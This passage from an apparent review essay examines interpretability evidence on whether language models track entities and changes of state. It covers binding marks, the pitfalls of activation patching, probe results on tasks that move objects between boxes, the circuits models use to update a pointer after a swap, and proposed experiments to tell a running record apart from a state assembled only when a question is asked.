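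The researchers found similar mixtures in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. This may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

### An index to the text, or a record of who has what

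A mark such as "the second drink" records the order in which a writer mentions things, and the final step of the lookup copies a word from the text. When the mark is vague, the model tends to confuse neighbouring items in the list. Readers who had memorized a building's layout, by contrast, had the best access to things near the character in the building. The mechanism therefore looks like an index to the text, and a program could have an excellent index without representing a restaurant.

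But the marks at "coffee" already connect a character, a container and a drink, so they form a small structured record, whereas an index entry normally leads to a passage that someone then has to read. The model can also use these records for combinations that no text described. After Feng and Steinhardt's swap, the model answers as though Alice lived in Bangkok, and combines the new pairing with its general knowledge of capitals. The same kind of mark also works for people, fruit and shapes. Tang and colleagues found that when a sentence puts a new object into a box, models pass on its position in the same way as for objects in the opening description.

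It also matters little that the labels come from the order of mention, because "the first character" could name a human reader's mental stand-in for Peter.

On balance, the evidence fits a well-organized textbase. In these experiments, the text states nearly every fact in a single clause. The experiments meet the fifth criterion for a situation model, that the representation is used to produce answers, better than any probing study does. But they hardly test for unstated consequences, and most of their texts describe no changes to the situation. When Oh and Demberg included a swap of two boxes' contents, the models seemed to redirect the lookup when they reached the question instead of rewriting the whole record.

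An experiment could separate the two views more sharply. Suppose a text describes 20 guests seated around a table, each eating a different dish, but introduces them in an order unrelated to their seats. Researchers could patch in a vague mark from the middle of the list and look at the model's wrong answers. If the model named dishes from neighbouring sentences, the marks would track the order of the text, whereas dishes from neighbouring seats would mean that the marks track the seating it describes.

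### How patches can mislead

Some of these studies patched only part of a hidden state, a subspace that seemed to hold one kind of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected by activating what they call a dormant parallel pathway, even though the model does not normally use that subspace in this way.

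For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the cup holds coffee and −1 if it holds tea, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. The hidden states are therefore (1, 0) for coffee and (−1, 0) for tea, and replacing one with the other has no effect on the answer. Now suppose a researcher patches only the average of the two numbers, which is 0.5 for coffee and −0.5 for tea. To change the average from coffee's value to tea's, the patch subtracts 1 from both numbers, which gives (0, −1). Later layers respond to the −1, and the answer may change to "tea". The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the average to keep track of the drink.

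Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, but they ask for additional evidence that a subspace is the right one. In this example, patching the whole hidden state would have exposed the mistake. The 2025 study by Prakash and colleagues patched both a subspace and the whole hidden state at the final colon, and the answers changed to "beer" and "tea" in the same layers either way.

A second objection concerns studies that try to match a network to an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with variables such as "which drink", then train a function to translate hidden states into those variables and back. If swapping a variable's value changes the network's output in the same way as the algorithm's, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions,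 any algorithm can be matched to any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that the hidden states preserve the whole input. A powerful enough translation can then compute the variable even if the network doesn't, and construct a hidden state that produces the required output.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Their nonlinear translation matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights with 100% accuracy, even though such models cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

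Powerful probes have the same problem, and the most useful check in both cases is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. The problem does not directly undermine the main results on binding, because those studies patched whole hidden states or relied on linear methods. Because of those choices, however, they could miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

Prakash and colleagues, like Yamakoshi and colleagues, patched mainly examples that the model had answered correctly. Their circuits therefore explain successes, and a model may do something quite different when it fails. For instance, when OLMo 2 13B named Marta instead of David as the person who put the wine in the garage, it could have bound the wrong person to that event, or bound the right person and then followed the wrong pointer. Patching in David's mark at the final token would help distinguish these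 cases, because it should correct the answer only if the model had bound the right person to the event.

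## Causal interventions on changes of state

A record of statements and a model of a situation differ most when something changes. After Anna takes the key out of the box, the earlier sentence about putting it there is still in the text, but it no longer describes where the key is. Most of the experiments on binding avoided this problem because nothing changed in their texts. Tang and colleagues studied the boxes task including its changes of state, mainly in CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B.

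In one of the texts, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Each of the other boxes holds one object. Someone puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and a correct continuation names the peach, the watch and the apple.

### Looking for a running record

A model could keep a record of what all seven boxes contain and update it after each change. Its hidden states at the end of the text would then encode the contents of every box. Or it could leave each fact encoded at the point where it appears in the text, and gather the facts about Box 1 only when the question mentions Box 1.

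Tang and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the last token, "the", using a separate probe for each of the 100 objects in their texts. "Global" probes predicted which box held the object, if any. "Local" probes predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama-13B's global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar gap. Other probes could detect whether an object had been mentioned at all, so the last token carried information about the rest of the text, but that information was not sorted by box.

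A probe can score highly by always answering "not in the box", which makes the 90% accuracy less impressive. If a text mentions ten objects and two of them are in Box 1, such a probe is right 80% of the time. An appendix reports that the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. Probes at the box numbers in the earlier sentences, which had to detect what that box held so far, found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive answers were right. The model therefore seems to assemble a box's contents at "the", after the question has named the box.

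However, the probes on the earlier sentences used only the model's final layer. Other information about boxes and objects is easiest to read in much earlier layers, so these probes could have missed a record there. Tang and colleagues also report that probes did worse at the full stop after the last change than at "the", although the full stop is a more natural place for a running record.

A model could also start late and still work through the changes in order, in successive layers of the last token. For example, it might represent Box 1 as holding the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. Probes for the earlier contents should then do best in earlier layers. But the earlier contents were harder to read than the final ones, and were most readable in about the same layers. One would expect this if the model collected everything in parallel, because the earlier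 lists partly overlap with the final one.

Transformers trained on swaps, by contrast, combined neighbouring steps over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the wording of the boxes task, which names the object in every change. A model can find the watch by searching for sentences about Box 1, without tracking what was in the box before.

The models were also not very good at the task with the prompt that the probes used, which gave neither instructions nor worked examples. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's exact contents in at most 28.5% of cases, regardless of the number of changes, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. Llama 3.1 70B managed between 26% and 56%. With two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B reached 91.3% after one change to the box and 57.3% after seven, but the probes did not use that prompt. Probing a model that usually fails the task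 is a poor way to look for a running record, and there is some evidence that worked examples alter the mechanism in CodeLlama-13B.

### How models add and remove objects

To add an object, models reuse the lookup that earlier work had traced for objects in an opening description. Tang and colleagues showed this with pairs of texts such as these:

| | Opening | Changes | In Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
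| Original text | Apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2 | Map added to Box 3, then photo to Box 1 | Apple, photo |
| Text that supplies the patch | Cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1 | Pear added to Box 1, then pin to Box 3 | Orange, pear |

Patching the last token in CodeLlama-13B's middle layers made the model favour "jade" and "map". Neither object is in Box 1 in the original text, but the jade is second in the opening and the map is first among the additions, the same positions that the orange and the pear have in the other text. The patch therefore carried the objects' positions in the text. The same part of the hidden state carried these positions for objects in the opening and for added objects, although the heads that first connect an object to its box were mostly different for the two kinds.

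Removal needs a different mechanism, because retrieving an object more effectively doesn't help the model leave it out. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". The sentence lowered the apple's rank, relative to other objects, among the model's candidates for the next word. It did so even when the question was about a different box, though by less. Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested showed the same pattern.

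They suspected that the model attaches a mark for "removed" to something in the sentence, and trained probes to find it. For each pair of an object and a box, the probes had to distinguish "never there", "there" and "removed". The probes succeeded at both the object's name and the box number, but did better at the box number.

To find out which mark the model uses, they erased the information that the probe relied on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, erasing means

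*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 1), which has no component along *w*. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark at the object's name in an early layer, the model often listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, so the model was not using the information there to leave the object out, even though the probe had been more accurate at that position.

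For additions, the result was reversed. Erasing the mark at the box number removed only the new object from the answer, and erasing it at the object's name worked less well. So "Put the watch into Box 1" connects the watch with Box 1, while "Remove the jar from Box 2" mostly marks the jar as removed. A move marks the apple as removed and also connects it with its new box.

The model also does not combine the marks into a record of the changes. If one sentence says that someone removes the apple from Box 1 and the next says that they remove the banana from Box 2, a probe on the second sentence detects the apple's removal hardly better than chance. Each mark stays in its own sentence until the question. Tang and colleagues could not find the attention heads that carry it to the answer, so this half of the mechanism is still unexplained.

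### Three texts that the mark gets wrong

A mark on the jar works well as long as there is only one jar and nobody brings it back. Tang and colleagues used these limits to predict the errors described earlier, on texts about a pill, a peach and a hat. In the table, "left out" is the share of texts in which the model omitted the object that the mark was predicted to suppress, and "repaired" is the share of those errors that erasing the mark corrected.

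| Text | Correct contents | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 3 holds a hat. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. Box 3 now contains … | Hat | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 now contains … | Jar, pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 a peach. Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts a peach in Box 0. Box 0 now contains … | Apple, peach | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

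The text about the pills is the best test, since the one about the hat can be read another way. But even in simple texts where someone only adds an object, CodeLlama-13B named just 66% of the objects it should have. This tendency to omit objects probably explains some of the missing pills. It does not seem to explain most of them, because erasing one mark in one sentence brought the pill back in 73% of the failures. That figure is somewhat inflated, since it comes from whichever layer worked best.

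Erasing the mark corrects the answer about Box 3, but the model would probably then also list the pill in Box 0, where it no longer is, because erasing the mark in ordinary texts had this effect. The model lacks a mark that applies to only one box and that it actually uses.

The peach is harder to repair in CodeLlama-13B. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the order of events, since the model also has to recognize that the peach came back after it was gone. Llama 3.1 70B rarely fails here, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of texts. But its success does not show that it follows the order. In their example, the peach leaves Box 1 and arrives in Box 0, so a model could answer correctly by connecting each event with the right box and ignoring the order. Putting the peach back into Box 1 would be a better test, because then only the order would determine whether the box contains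 a peach.

### Redirecting a pointer after a swap

If a sentence says that the contents of two boxes were swapped but doesn't name the objects, it contains no object to mark. Oh and Demberg studied this case in four instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the items of Box S and Box R, and the model is asked which item Box R now contains.

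One possibility is that the model revises its record right after the swap, so that the sock belongs to Box R and the rabbit to Box S from then on. Oh and Demberg compare this to mental simulation and describe it as maintaining a situation model. The other possibility is that the original pairs stay as they were. If the rabbit's pair has mark 1, the sock's 2 and the toy's 3, the model only has to note that the swap exchanges two marks:

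1 → 2, 2 → 1, 3 → 3

A question about Box R starts from mark 1, changes it to 2 and fetches the object with mark 2, which is the sock.

The patching results favour this second account. Information about the sock went from its first mention to the answer without passing through Box R after the swap. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. Oh and Demberg also patched in hidden states from a text with a different arrangement, at either of two places. If the model had already revised its record at the full stop after the swap, a patch there should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only the box that the swap test was about. A patch at the final colon, after the question, had a stronger effect, consistent across all the boxes.

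This comparison favours the final colon, because any model must have nearly computed its answer by then. The full stop is also only one token, and the model might instead store a revised record at "Box S" and "Box R" in the swap sentence. But the small effect at the full stop shows that the model had processed the swap to some extent before the question.

Oh and Demberg then found that 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma 2 9B were enough to get most answers right. With the outputs of all the other heads replaced by averages, the model still gave the right object the highest score among the three in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads acts as the pointer. When the researchers replaced its attention pattern with the one from a text in which the answer was the first object mentioned, the score for "rabbit", the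 first object in the original text, rose sharply. When the other text differed only in its objects, copying the pattern had almost no effect, so these heads carry information about where to look for the answer, not about which object it is.

As Oh and Demberg note, the two studies agree on the main point, since neither found a finished new arrangement before the question. They found traces of the change in different places, on the object for a removal and on the boxes for a swap, but this follows from what each sentence names. The rebinding circuit looks like the more dependable of the two mechanisms, since changing a pointer from Box R to Box S leaves Box T unaffected. However, it was tested on an easier task. The main experiments used one swap among three boxes, and a check with five boxes added only a second, irrelevant swap. With several relevant swaps, the model would have to redirect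 the pointer repeatedly in the right order, and the study does not show whether it can.

### Does a state assembled on demand count?

These models do not have a situation model in Oh and Demberg's sense, because they do not revise one when the situation changes. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that looking up earlier text differs from maintaining a state. By "state" they mean a compact summary of everything the system knows about the situation, revised with each new input.

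Mozer and colleagues give the example of a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, but when asked the next question, it said Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Newer models make this mistake much less often. Mozer and colleagues attribute the mistake to the one-way flow of information through the layers, from shallow to deep. In Gemma 2 9B, the hidden state for "bank" represents the river meaning only in the deeper layers, and the shallow layers of later tokens cannot read from those. When the model processes a later question, it can therefore start again from the ambiguous word.

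The most serious objection to on-demand states is that if a model constructs each answer separately, nothing guarantees that its answers will be consistent. OLMo 2's conflicting answers about the wine are what one would expect from such a process. A reader with a single record of Fred at the river would use it to answer both questions.

One argument for on-demand states is that they are useful throughout a text, not only for answering a question at the end of a test. A language model predicts a next word at every point, and whenever the story returns to Box 1, the next words depend on what is in it. A model that can work out the contents each time they matter will predict the right events, which is the main purpose of a situation model. As Tang and colleagues point out, training may also do little to make a model compute facts that are irrelevant to what it is predicting.

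People also leave some details out of their representation of a situation until they need them. The minimalist account of inference and the weaker version of mental model theory that Kaup and colleagues defend both allow for this. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for it outside reading. In one of the experiments it reanalyses, people planned a route through a maze whose walls stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over them. A model that adds a wall to its representation only when the imagined route nears it predicted which walls people would uncover (*r* = 0.95). A rival model that represents the walls most useful for a plan predicted this less well (*r* = 0.74). On this view, people use the visible scene as an external memory and look at it when they need to, much as a transformer retrieves information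 from its text.

The parallel is only partial, because in this account people update the position of whatever they are imagining in motion at every step. They leave out the walls they have not reached, but they do not wait until afterwards to work out where they are in the maze. Readers also seem to do some updating when a situation changes, before anyone asks them about it. According to *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, the two main theories of updating agree that it takes extra working memory and tends to slow reading. So the work of Chen, Cheyette and colleagues supports a selective situation model better than one that exists only when someone asks.

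I would not make timing the test, because none of the five criteria requires a reader to update at a particular moment. The old fact only has to stop counting as current. The texts in which someone removes a pill do count against CodeLlama-13B. Even after the question, the state it assembles often does not match the situation, because the mark encodes that someone removed a pill but not which box it came from. Llama 3.1 70B does better but still fails on about a quarter of these texts. Gemma 2 9B's answers after a swap do match the situation, and the mechanism behind them can combine the swap with an earlier statement to produce a fact that neither sentence states. I would ​call this a small situation model of one box, although the model assembles it late. It would be more fully a situation model if the same mechanism also gave consistent answers to other questions about the same boxes.

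### An experiment that could decide

The probes do not rule out a running record spread across several tokens. Mozer and colleagues note that a transformer can split a state across its hidden states and update each part separately. The watch's location might be stored at one token and the apple's at another. Giving a probe all the tokens at once would not show whether the model keeps such a record, because the probe could then compute the locations itself, as Liu's decoder computed states from word embeddings alone.

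Larger models may also work differently. Claude Opus 4.5 followed about 131 random swaps among four places without writing anything down. Any given object would have moved in about half of them, so tracing it after the question would take about 65 lookups, each dependent on the one before. In Gemma 2 9B, redirecting the pointer even once involves heads in several successive layers. Unless the prompt identified the object before listing the swaps, Opus 4.5 probably did much of the computation while reading them, perhaps by combining them in pairs.

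Written reasoning makes the question harder to study because a running record that a model writes in its input window is part of the text. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes this window as the only memory a transformer has during use, and says the model can write to it. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing a record helps because the marks then have to last for only a short stretch. Mozer and colleagues regard the practice as an inefficient workaround, and compare the model to a reader who has to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related.

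A patching experiment could test whether a model keeps a running record, even one spread over many tokens. In one story, the key is in the blue box. Anna carries the blue box to the attic and the red box to the cellar, then makes tea. A second story is identical except that the key starts in the red box. Researchers would run the model on both stories, asking which room the key is in and allowing no written reasoning. They would then replace hidden states in the first story with those from the second, at every layer.

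| Hidden states replaced | Answer from a running record | Answer assembled when asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attic | Attic |
| Everything between the opening sentence and the question | Cellar | Attic |
| The opening sentence only | Attic | Cellar |

The words between the opening and the question are the same in both stories, so their hidden states can differ only because the model has carried forward information about the key. If these hidden states already encode that the key is in the cellar, replacing all of them should change the answer, regardless of which ones hold that information. If they encode only which box went where, the answer should still depend on the opening sentence. In the last row, the researchers would have to hold the later hidden states fixed to keep them from changing with the new opening.

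A mixed result is possible because a model might both carry the key's location forward and use the story's opening when it answers. The token for "blue" in the second sentence might also encode that the key is inside, even if the model has not connected the key with the attic. Replacing only the hidden states for the sentence about tea would help separate these cases. That sentence has nothing to do with boxes, so a change in the answer would be strong evidence that the model keeps the situation available as the story continues.

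The questions should also vary. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests a different kind of network with inputs that share the same full history of changes and differ only in which variable the question is about. Here, the same replacement should also change the answers to "What is in the attic?" and "Could Anna find the key without going downstairs?" If it changed only the answer about the key's room, the model would have carried forward a single fact rather than a situation. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that nobody has yet tested whether the mechanisms found in structured tasks operate in more natural stories. This design would work with stories like theirs about tidying a room, as long as some objects are carried inside others.
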